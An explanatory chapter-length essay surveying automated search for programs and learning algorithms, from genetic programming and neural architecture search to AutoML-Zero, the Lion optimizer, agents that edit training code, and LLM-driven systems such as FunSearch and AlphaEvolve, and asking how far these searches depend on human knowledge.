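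One of Yampolskiy's examples was a system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", followed by some stray characters, and about 6 million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". He admits he chose an extreme case but considers it typical of the field's exaggerated claims. Koza's circuits and lenses don't contradict him, because they are designs for physical devices, not software.

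Yampolskiy offered weaker evidence. He argued that scientists would run genetic programming indefinitely if longer runs kept producing worthwhile results, and that nobody did so because the results soon stop improving. Langdon and Banzhaf's populations were still improving after 100,000 generations, but only by tiny amounts and on an easy problem.

Yampolskiy considered several explanations, including bad programming, poor fitness functions and a fault in Darwin's theory, and settled on a lack of computing power. His conclusion adds that the space of working programs is very large and that these programs are isolated from one another. If computing power were the only problem, faster machines would gradually solve it, but if no series of small improvements leads to a working program, the search would still be guesswork even on a much faster machine. The long runs and the beginners' problems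 fit the isolation explanation better, since those searches had plenty of generations but often had no useful next step to select.

The main objection is that these runs lack a good enough evaluator. In a forum discussion of Yampolskiy's paper, one participant pointed out that the paper itself says a fitness function for complex software may have to be as complex as the software. Yampolskiy answers that human programmers manage without a better one, but, as the participant replied, people don't write software by evolutionary search. The participant also cited Avida, where complex behaviour does evolve under fitness functions closer to those in nature, and noted that Yampolskiy borrowed Shulman and Bostrom's computing estimates without their caveats.

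The objection is convincing for an operating system, but it explains less about the beginners' problems, where the search often fails even when researchers can generate a million correct examples. On those problems, a finished program passes the test, but a half-finished one gets too little credit. Yampolskiy partly concedes the point about evaluators at the end of his paper, where he suggests that a future AI with human-level general ability could make it possible to evolve software by supplying an intelligent fitness function.

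His verdict is now mostly of historical interest. Language models write far larger programs than his one-hour test requires. They were trained on human-written code, so their success doesn't refute his claim about starting from scratch, which developers no longer need to do.

### Evolution or random edits?

Code can lose its context when random edits move it, but a person or language model that can read the surrounding code can rename a variable or add a missing loop when moving a line. Langdon's explanation of bloat also depends on edits being placed blindly. A limit on program size can control the growth directly.

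Selection itself causes convergence. Any search that repeatedly builds on the best members of a small population can lose alternatives it will need later, even if its edits are good. Larger populations and lexicase selection both reduce the problem.

When a program discards information as it runs, a test of its final output often can't confirm that a change deep in the code is correct, even if a skilled editor knows it is. This is true whoever wrote the program. Testing smaller parts separately gives the search more information, if someone can write those tests.

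## Automated machine learning and its search spaces

Genetic programming often stalls because a half-finished program gets no credit. Neural networks are easier to search. Most sensible designs learn something, and a small change to a design usually changes its score only a little, so the search nearly always has a useful next step. AutoML depends on this and on how much people decide before the search begins.

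### What AutoML searches for

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple calculations. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training shows the network many examples and adjusts the weights so that its outputs get closer to the right answers. AutoML can search for three things:

- **Settings**, also called hyperparameters, are numbers that someone fixes before training starts. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.
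- **The architecture** is the plan of the network: which calculations it makes, in what order, and how the layers connect.
- **The training algorithm** is the rule for changing the weights.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides the search for a network design into three parts. The search space is the set of designs that the search can produce. The search method picks which of them to try. The evaluator estimates how good each one is, usually by training a network and testing it on examples held back from training. For example, a search space with three possible learning rates and four possible depths has 12 designs. If the search method tries them all, the evaluator trains 12 networks.

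### Neural architecture search

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network to design others. This small network, the "controller," chose the number of filters in each layer and their height and width. A filter is a small window that a network slides over a picture to detect patterns. The computer built each design, trained it and measured its accuracy. It then adjusted the controller by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to high scores.

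Each layer had four options for each of the three choices, or 64 combinations. A network of 15 layers therefore had about 10<sup>27</sup> variants, not counting the ways the controller could connect the layers.

The task was to sort the tiny pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs (graphics chips). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, reports that this took two weeks, equivalent to about 30 years on a single GPU. After further tuning of settings, the best network misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures. That beat the previous best network of a similar design by 0.09 percentage points, but another hand-designed version had already reached an error rate of 3.46%.

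The controller got better at proposing designs during the run, which is a limited kind of second-order improvement. But it only learned which options worked in this search space, and Zoph and Le did not use it to design a better controller.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution instead. People had already fixed the network's overall plan as a stack of repeated blocks, called cells, so the search designed only two kinds of cell. A mutation changed one operation in a cell or the source of its input. At each step, the search picked 25 networks from a population of 100 and mutated a copy of the best one. The new network replaced the oldest one in the population, not the worst. This kept the population from settling on a few designs too early, which had happened in Langdon's small populations.

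The search took about a week on 450 GPUs and tested 20,000 networks. The researchers then enlarged the best design by hand. The result, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones, with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under the same conditions. Evolution found good designs soonest, but reinforcement learning ended at a similar accuracy, and both did better than random search.

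Most of the computing in these searches went into training every candidate from scratch. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network that contains every candidate, then testing a candidate by switching on only the connections it uses. A whole search then takes about as much computing as fully training one network, though the scores are less accurate because thousands of designs share the same weights. DARTS, one of the best-known systems of this kind, needed only two days on one GPU for a search on a language task. Weight sharing made automated search far faster, but researchers invented the method themselves.

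### Random search comes close

Li and Talwalkar suspected that the elaborate search methods helped less than they seemed to, so they tried two simple alternatives. In the first, they picked designs at random, trained them briefly, kept the best quarter for four times as much training, and repeated this. In the second, they used weight sharing but chose candidates at random.

One of their tests was to predict the next word in a text. The score, perplexity, measures how uncertain a network is about that word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 56 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 56 equally likely words.

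| Method | Search cost in GPU-days | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with weight sharing | 1.25 | 55.5 |
| DARTS, run again by Li and Talwalkar | 2 | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 2 | 56.4 |
| Best hand-designed network | None | 54.4 |

The hand-designed network had an improved output layer that the others lacked and that would probably have helped them too. The differences between the three searches are small and could be due to chance, since a second run of random search with weight sharing scored 56.5. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, another leading weight-sharing system, and DARTS did better than both.

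Earlier papers had made random search look worse by testing only a few random designs. On the language task, the paper that introduced ENAS compared it with one random design, and the DARTS paper used eight. Li and Talwalkar tested more than 300, using about as much computing as DARTS. They also checked 12 recent architecture-search papers from leading conferences, and none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly.

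If one design in 100 is excellent, 300 random picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Picking the best of 300 also uses at most about 8 bits of information from the tests. Everything else in the winning network, including the layer types, how cells repeat and the training method, came from the people who set up the search.

The AmoebaNet experiments suggest that a better search method helps even in a space full of good designs. But the random search in that comparison fully trained every design it picked, and Li and Talwalkar point out that random search can be orders of magnitude faster if it stops training the bad ones early. In these searches, most of the quality of the results seems to come from the people who defined the search space.

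### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to leave as little as possible to the designer. Their search built whole learning algorithms from 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a list of numbers by a constant, rather than arranging ready-made layers. They included only operations typically taught by high school and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

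Each program had three parts. "Setup" prepared the memory, "Predict" gave an answer for an example, and "Learn" could use the right answer to change the memory. The evaluator ran Predict and then Learn on each training example, then ran only Predict on new examples and measured the errors.

On the simplest tasks, the right answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. A Learn function for this needs only four instructions:

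1. Subtract the prediction from the right answer to get the error.
2. Multiply the error by the learning rate.
3. Multiply the inputs by the result.
4. Add this to the weights.

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model has one weight, currently 2. The input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The model predicts 2 × 3, or 6, so the error is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 0.1 × 3 × 3, or 0.9, and the new prediction is 8.7.

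Only about one random program in 10 million did as well as a hand-written reference, even though the researchers had fixed the length of the programs for this test and supplied only the operations needed. On slightly harder tasks, good programs were as rare as one in a trillion, or about 40 bits. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew with difficulty.

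The best-known result came from data that another neural network, the "teacher", had labelled. When the search used one teacher, the winning program contained the teacher's weights. With 100 tasks, each from a teacher with different weights, a program could succeed only by learning, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard way to apply gradient descent to a network with several layers. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error. However, the researchers had again fixed the program's length to match a known solution and supplied the operations that such a network uses, so the search had to find the right arrangement of parts that people had chosen.

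Other experiments removed those restrictions. Programs started empty and had to learn to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures apart, such as cats and trucks. The search used 10,000 processor cores, each of which could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, the search could process about 10 trillion programs in five days, including duplicates. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a simple two-layer network on new pairs of classes.

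The best program found by the search classified 84.1% of full-size images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network, and it also beat the network on three other image datasets. The search had rediscovered several known techniques, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from every stage of training. Real and colleagues removed these techniques from the program one at a time and confirmed that each helped.

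The search also adapted algorithms to the task. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could be longer. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate using the average of the network's weights, and none of the comparison runs did. Real and colleagues don't know why this technique helps, but it may be the closest the project came to finding something new.

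The search used very small tasks, though, in which programs received each picture as 8 to 256 numbers instead of the full 3,072. The 84% accuracy with two classes was also far from the best at the time, since the networks from Li and Talwalkar's random search got about 97% right with ten classes. AutoML-Zero could not express convolution, the sliding of filters over a picture, which most good image classifiers of the time used. It would also have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately, because its programs had no loops. People still had to clean up the winning programs, for example where a calculation happened to give a good learning rate on the search tasks but would not elsewhere.

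### The Lion optimizer

Three years later, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), also mostly by researchers at Google, described a more practical search. It looked only for the optimizer, the part of a training algorithm that decides how far to move each weight. The search started from AdamW, the standard hand-designed optimizer, and evolved it by inserting, deleting or altering instructions, using 45 mathematical functions.

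Good programs were rare here too. A random search of more than 2 million programs found nothing nearly as good as AdamW. Evolution beat random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, although each had four times as much computing power. This is good evidence that, on the small tasks used for testing, the wider space contained a better optimizer than tuning AdamW could produce.

Each test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and the whole search used about 3,000 chip-days. Many winners did well only on the small test tasks, but the optimizer was meant for training runs that could be more than 10,000 times larger. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and dropped those that no longer beat the standard optimizer.

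About 70% of the instructions in the evolved programs did nothing, and the computer removed these automatically. People then simplified the chosen program further. They found that they could delete an arcsine function without any loss, and that three other instructions together only worked out whether a number was positive or negative. The result was Lion, which can be written in three lines:

*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

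*w* ← *w* − *η*(*u* + *λw*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

In this rule, *w* is a weight, *g* is the latest gradient (the direction and steepness of the error), *m* is a running average of past gradients, and *η* is the learning rate. The term *λw* gradually shrinks large weights. The sign function gives +1 or −1, so apart from this shrinking, every weight moves by the same amount however steep its gradient is. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two. Earlier hand-designed optimizers also used the sign of the gradient, but they updated the running average differently.

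Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computing for some training runs to as little as a fifth. Google also used it in a system for search advertising. On the team's largest collection of text, models trained with Lion predicted words no better than those trained with the usual optimizer, but they did slightly better on other language tasks.

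Later comparisons were less favourable to Lion. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes a comparison in which AdamW did slightly better than Lion on a small language model, and suggests that inventors may be better at tuning their own optimizer than its rivals. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned 11 optimizers and found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but fell further behind as models got larger. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that Lion could beat AdamW on a model with 124 million weights if it processed enough text at each step, but not on one with 720 million.

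The fastest optimizers in Wen and colleagues' tests were designed by hand. They included Muon and SOAP, which treat the weights of a layer as a grid instead of adjusting each one separately. These optimizers trained the smallest models up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. The advantage may not keep shrinking as models grow. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, adapted Muon and SOAP for large-scale training at Nvidia and found that both consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights.

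Lion is still an impressive result for an automated search, since it roughly matched an optimizer that had been standard for years and used less memory. But it was not the large improvement that the first tests suggested. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that any optimizer found on small tasks needs careful checking at other sizes.

### Agents that edit training code

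A language-model agent can rewrite the training code directly, so its search space includes every program it can write. A better training algorithm would improve every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that for self-improvement to compound, most of the gain has to come from improving training algorithms.

One early system, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, gives an agent a single file of training code and lets it change anything in it, including the architecture and the optimizer. Each test is a five-minute training run, so one machine can do up to 288 a day. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the agent mostly tuned settings, and two older tuning methods, CMA-ES and TPE, did this better.

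AI4AI-Bench tests agents on ten research projects. Eight have different kinds of training algorithms, and two have methods for modifying networks already trained. An agent has four hours on one powerful GPU to improve a project's code, using a quick approximate test. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could not use. A score of 0 means the model has learned nothing, 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result.

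Across 290 attempts with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, the average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The agent did worse than the original algorithm in 124 attempts, 19 of which produced no usable model.

The averages understate the agents' performance, because a perfect score is often impossible. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. An agent that cut the perplexity on that task from 53.4 to 13.0, a very large improvement, scored 0.42. The benchmark also has no scores from human experts, so it can't show whether people would have done better in four hours.

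Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the changes that agents made in 263 submissions. In 141, the agent changed only how the training ran, such as its length or learning rate. In the other 122, the agent changed how the model learned, for example by using a different measure of error or new training data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group.

Stronger agents were also more likely to make such changes, so the gap doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped. Leaving out one task, where a few agents got perfect scores, cuts the gap by nearly half. When agents were allowed to reason for longer, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

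The most successful agents often changed the problem. One project used reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve puzzles, with a success rate of 17%. Some agents instead generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves, which raised the rate to 100%. On another task, which was to combine 72 trained networks into one, an agent first built a faster way to test combinations, cutting the time per test from about 190 seconds to 0.38.

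That faster test is a small example of second-order improvement, since it made every later trial on the task 500 times faster. But nothing carried over between tasks in the benchmark, so the gain could not build up. Copying expert moves is also a long-established technique. The agent's contribution was identifying it as suitable for this problem, which a search over settings could not have done.

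### Whether wider search spaces have led to larger discoveries

So far, wider searches have mostly not produced larger gains. Wen and colleagues got one of their largest gains by tuning a single setting, the learning rate, in a widely used recipe for a small language model, which made training up to twice as fast. None of the new optimizers they tested beat a well-tuned AdamW by that much.

A wide space also takes a lot of computation to search. Good programs are rarer in a wider space, so a search has to test more candidates and use less computation on each. Testing one candidate could take hours in Zoph and Le's search, up to 20 minutes in the search for Lion, and less than a millisecond in AutoML-Zero. Tests that short require tiny tasks, and a program that does best on a tiny task may be useless on a large one.

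*OPTScientist* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in the search for optimizers. Unrestricted code search produces many programs that don't work, while narrow spaces yield only variants of known methods. Its search uses a special programming language that rules out many badly formed optimizers but allows several quite different kinds.

Language models make wide spaces easier to search because they don't write programs at random. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) started with a very basic program that learns how to search for the best solution to a problem. One agent, free to change the whole method, rewrote the program's code over 100 rounds, while another revised both agents' instructions. The final versions beat the best human-made methods on three groups of standard test problems. These problems were artificial and had at most a few dozen variables, so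 they were much smaller than the problem of training a language model.

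## Language models as the source of new program variants

Many useful changes to a program involve several lines, and random edits almost never get all of them right. A language model trained on a lot of code can often make the whole change in a single edit. Each of its edits takes far more computing than a random one, so a search tries fewer programs, but more of them run and more are useful.

### Evolution through Large Models

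*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared a language model's edits with random mutation. The model had learned from changes to programs on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to predict each change from the old file and the programmer's short message explaining the change. To get a mutation, the researchers gave the model a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function".

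The comparison used a short program that adds four bits and reports whether the total is odd. The researchers put in up to five bugs: four wrong variable names and a division by three that should have been by two. A mutation had to fix all the bugs in one step. Each extra bug made success by random mutation many times less likely. None of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five bugs, but the language model's edits sometimes did. Extra wrong names hardly lowered the model's success rate, but it fell when the researchers added the division bug.

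Random mutation needs a separate chance correction for each wrong name, while the language model can correct all four with one kind of change. However, the test favours the language model, because programmers make this kind of correction all the time.

In the main experiment, the search evolved Python programs that build simple two-dimensional robots out of weights and springs. It used MAP-Elites, a method that sorted the robots into 1,728 categories by height, width and mass, and kept the one that travelled furthest in each. A new robot competed only with similar ones, so no single design could take over the way one did in Langdon's small populations. Each run started from a crude hand-written robot and tested about a million edits. Most runs filled nearly every category, although the model had not been trained on such robots.

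Lehman and colleagues then trained the model further on the edits that the search had kept, and later runs did much better. This is second-order improvement, because the results of the search improved the model that generates its variants. They did only one round of it.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, applied the idea to open problems in mathematics (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). It paired a language model with an evaluator that ran every program, because language models often produce plausible but false statements. FunSearch stored programs in separate groups, called islands, to keep them varied. In each round, it put several high-scoring programs into the prompt (the text given to the model), the model wrote a new program based on them, and the evaluator scored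 it. Good programs went back into the store. The search beat the best-known results on some important problems, but it evolved only a single function of 10 to 20 lines and typically needed millions of samples from the model.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a successor that can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file and usually needs only thousands of samples. A person writes the evaluator, supplies a starting program and marks the parts that may change. The system then repeats this loop:

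1. It picks one stored program to improve, and several others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. A person can add background, such as equations or a research paper.
3. A language model writes an edit, as a list of passages to find and text to replace them with. Most edits come from a fast version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, and some from a slower and stronger one.
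4. The computer applies the edit and runs the new program on easy tests. Only promising programs go on to harder tests, which can take hours.
5. The program and its scores go into the store, which uses islands and a method like MAP-Elites to keep good programs of different kinds.

In an example from the paper, the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the current version, with an accuracy of 86.2%, and an earlier one with 79.6%. The model generates an edit that enlarges the network and replaces the optimizer Adam with AdamW, with a note that AdamW is generally better. AutoML-Zero had to rediscover standard techniques by testing huge numbers of programs, but a language model can include them in its first edit.

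AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its prompts, which is another small case of second-order improvement. The language model proposes new instructions, and the system stores and selects them much as it does programs.

### AlphaEvolve's results

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. It uses complex numbers and takes 48 multiplications of single numbers, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49. That remained the lowest known count for 56 years among methods that work for ordinary numbers and can be reused on larger matrices.

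AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. Fifteen successive edits turned a standard program into the one that succeeded. Some of these edits used familiar techniques, such as AdamW and added noise, though Novikov and colleagues also credit the system with several original ideas. The method saves about 2% of the multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly, so 16 × 16 matrices take 2,304 multiplications instead of 2,401. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best-known method for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

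Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best-known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, usually by a little. It raised the record for the largest sum of radii of 26 circles that fit in a square from 2.6340 to 2.6358. It also raised the record for the number of equal balls that can touch a central ball in 11 dimensions without overlapping from 592 to 593.

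The results at Google were more directly useful. When a computer in a data centre runs out of memory, its free processors sit idle, and the reverse can happen too. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that reduces this waste by choosing which machine should get a job:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, *m* is the share of its free memory, and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would use half of both on one machine, which scores −3, and half the free processors but only an eighth of the free memory on another, which scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine because it would use both resources evenly. Google now uses the formula in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, according to measurements made after the change.

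AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices on Google's AI chips. The kernel cuts large matrices into pieces that suit the chip, and it ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule for cutting them than with the rule experts had written. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of it. Optimizing the kernel took days instead of months. Gemini had therefore helped to speed up its own training, but the gain was too small to be much evidence of whether such gains can build on each other.

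One of AlphaEvolve's results, the removal of some unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, was not a real gain because Google's other design tools had found the same improvement independently.

### Which parts of AlphaEvolve matter

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, on the matrix problem and on the problem of touching balls. Every removal made the results clearly worse, averaged over three runs. In one version, the model got the original program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. In another, the prompt contained no background about the problem. On the matrix problem, they also separately tested using only a small language model, keeping the prompt instructions fixed, and allowing changes to just one part of the program.

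Unlike FunSearch, which gained nothing from larger language models, AlphaEvolve did worse with a small one, so its search gets better whenever Google trains a better Gemini. That supports the case for acceleration, but most of the improvement comes from outside AlphaEvolve's own loop.

These tests don't show that AlphaEvolve needs to be so complicated. They cover only two problems, and removing a part from a system designed to use it is a weaker test than comparing the full system with the best simple alternative.

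### Fewer samples, and cheaper ones

ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer samples. It rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several language models to use. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve's published run on the 26-circle problem took 150 generations and cost about $12. The run slightly beat AlphaEvolve's record.

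Part of this efficiency came from people, who wrote a prompt that stated the best known result and suggested putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three when Gideoni and colleagues removed most of the expert advice.

They then compared ShinkaEvolve with two very simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. One method asked the model for many programs independently and kept the best. The other asked for a batch of programs, put a random selection of those that ran into the next prompt, regardless of their scores, and repeated this a few times.

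| Problem (higher is better) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Batches based on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spread-out points in a triangle | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Balls touching in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

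Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and batches did so on six. Of the three methods, only the two that built on earlier programs beat the old human record of 2.6340 for the circles. None of the three came near AlphaEvolve on the touching balls, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so its lead there may have little to do with its search method. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, which makes small differences unreliable.

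*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the number of tokens roughly determines the cost of running a language model. An evolutionary edit used about six times as many tokens as an independent program, mainly because its prompt contains earlier programs, so comparing equal numbers of programs gives evolution about six times the token budget.

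Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs for each combination of method and task. When both approaches used the same number of tokens, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the task of placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. On this task, refining a good arrangement keeps producing better ones.

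Evolution beat independent sampling by only 1 to 4% on a circle-packing task, but a lead that small can still matter, since AlphaEvolve had set its record for 26 circles by a margin of 0.07%. The comparison also ended while the evolutionary runs were still improving and independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, so larger budgets would probably favour evolution more.

One of the three methods, EvoX, changes its own rule for selecting programs during a run. At equal cost, it did slightly better than OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, on four of the five tasks and tied on the fifth. The differences are too small to be strong evidence for second-order improvement. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, also found that the ranking of such methods changes with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst in a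 single run was the best of the three when each had 40 runs.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the most basic part of evolution, with no recombination and no store of other programs. In each round, a language model wrote 512 different edits of the best program so far, and the highest-scoring one replaced it if it was at least as good. The method set a new record for the 26 circles among published methods after 14 rounds and less than five hours on eight H100 chips, using a model small enough for many laboratories to run. It also did better on that problem than repeatedly editing the original program. On the problem of sums and differences of sets, it did worse than AlphaEvolve and no better than repeated sampling.

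Building on the best program clearly helps on some problems, but many of the methods for keeping a varied population seem unnecessary on these tasks. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue for one of these methods, recombination, in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*. A model that writes an answer from start to finish nearly always produces something to which it assigns a fairly high probability. Joining the beginning of one answer to the end of another can give a combination that the model would almost never write. Most such combinations may be useless, as they often are in genetic programming, so their system also divides each task into smaller goals and gives credit for each. It beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on three sets of open problems.

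Newer systems have beaten several of AlphaEvolve's records. Beck and colleagues list a result of 1.21 on a problem about sums and differences of sets, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.1584. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve for harder mathematics. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve found new structures for proofs in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Some of these results concern how hard it is even to approximate the shortest route through a set of places.

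### What the edits change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on mathematics and programming problems. At 36 points where a run had found a new best program, they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. In the typical case, every new program ran, none was identical to the original, and they scored about 76% as high. Language models therefore produce useful variants fairly reliably, at least from a good prompt. Without such a prompt, they do worse on some tasks. In Oved and colleagues' experiments, 38% of the independent programs for planning data transfers between data centres failed with an error.

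In runs of 100 rounds, the final program was typically only six edits away from the starting one in mathematics and four in programming. The other edits did not lead to the final program. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, often only five rounds before. A random mutation is very unlikely to restore a deleted line word for word, but a language model tends to return to the same ideas. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) points out that existing theory about population sizes in evolutionary search assumes random mutation, so it may not apply to language models.

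The most common kind of edit adjusted numbers such as step sizes. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard AutoML method, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the end of the run. The later rounds had mostly done work that this tuning could do with less computation.

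Larger changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. Edits that added an existing software library were the most likely to do so, but there were only about a hundred of them, and the language model that sorted the edits was least reliable at recognising this type. The finding makes sense, because a library may contain years of work by specialists that a program can use with a single line of code.

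### A search that starts from human culture

Language models learn from human writing, so program searches that use them start from what human culture has already produced. This makes it harder to say what it would mean for these searches to outpace culture.

One view is that language models are a faster form of cultural evolution. When a language model edits code, it mostly reuses methods that people worked out. The robots in Lehman and colleagues' experiment evolved better when the programs looked like ordinary Python, because the model had seen more such code. On this view, AlphaEvolve resembles writing or printing, which also sped up the culture that produced them.

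Testing supplies little information, which supports this view. Choosing the best of 512 programs supplies at most 9 bits, so the 14 rounds behind the new circle record supplied at most about 126 bits, as much as 16 letters of plain text. The rest of the winning program came from the language model, the prompt and chance.

People also decide what to search for. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to set them up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The choice of setup can matter more than the search. On a problem from the mathematics of waves, AlphaEvolve and the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested all lowered the best-known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521.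 When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

The reply is that the discoveries go beyond anything people had found. Mathematicians had spent decades looking for a better way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices, so the model can't have copied its method from its training data. The simple methods that matched some of AlphaEvolve's records can't have copied them either, because their model's training data ended several months before Google published those records. Human inventors also start from culture. Strassen learned mathematics from other people, and his method is still considered a discovery.

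This reply is right about the results, but it doesn't show that the process could work without people. A search can produce new knowledge and still depend on human knowledge for its edits, its problems and its tests. The degree of dependence varies. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting program and the advice from the prompt, their best result for the circles stayed the same, but their results on a problem about overlapping functions got much worse. Even then, the model had everything it had learned in training. A search with no cultural inheritance would be more like genetic programming, which struggled with beginners' exercises.

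A fair test of these systems' pace would therefore compare people who have them with people who don't. The work on Google's kernel is a small example, since engineers who had needed months for it got a better result in days with one of these systems. This supports the claim that software can speed up culture, which is weaker than the claim that software outpaces culture.

The distinction could become less clear if models learn more from the results of searches and less from human writing. Lehman and colleagues took a step in this direction when they used the robots from their search to train a new model, which learned to design robots for different terrains. People had written only a few crude examples of such robots, and the search produced the rest of the training data. But they could collect so many good examples without human judgment because a simulator could score each robot automatically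 and with little computation.

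## Early designs for programs that improve their own improver

AlphaEvolve and similar systems improve their own improver only in small ways, such as by evolving the wording of their prompts. Researchers began trying more ambitious designs in the 1970s, long before language models could write code.

### Telling the two kinds of improvement apart

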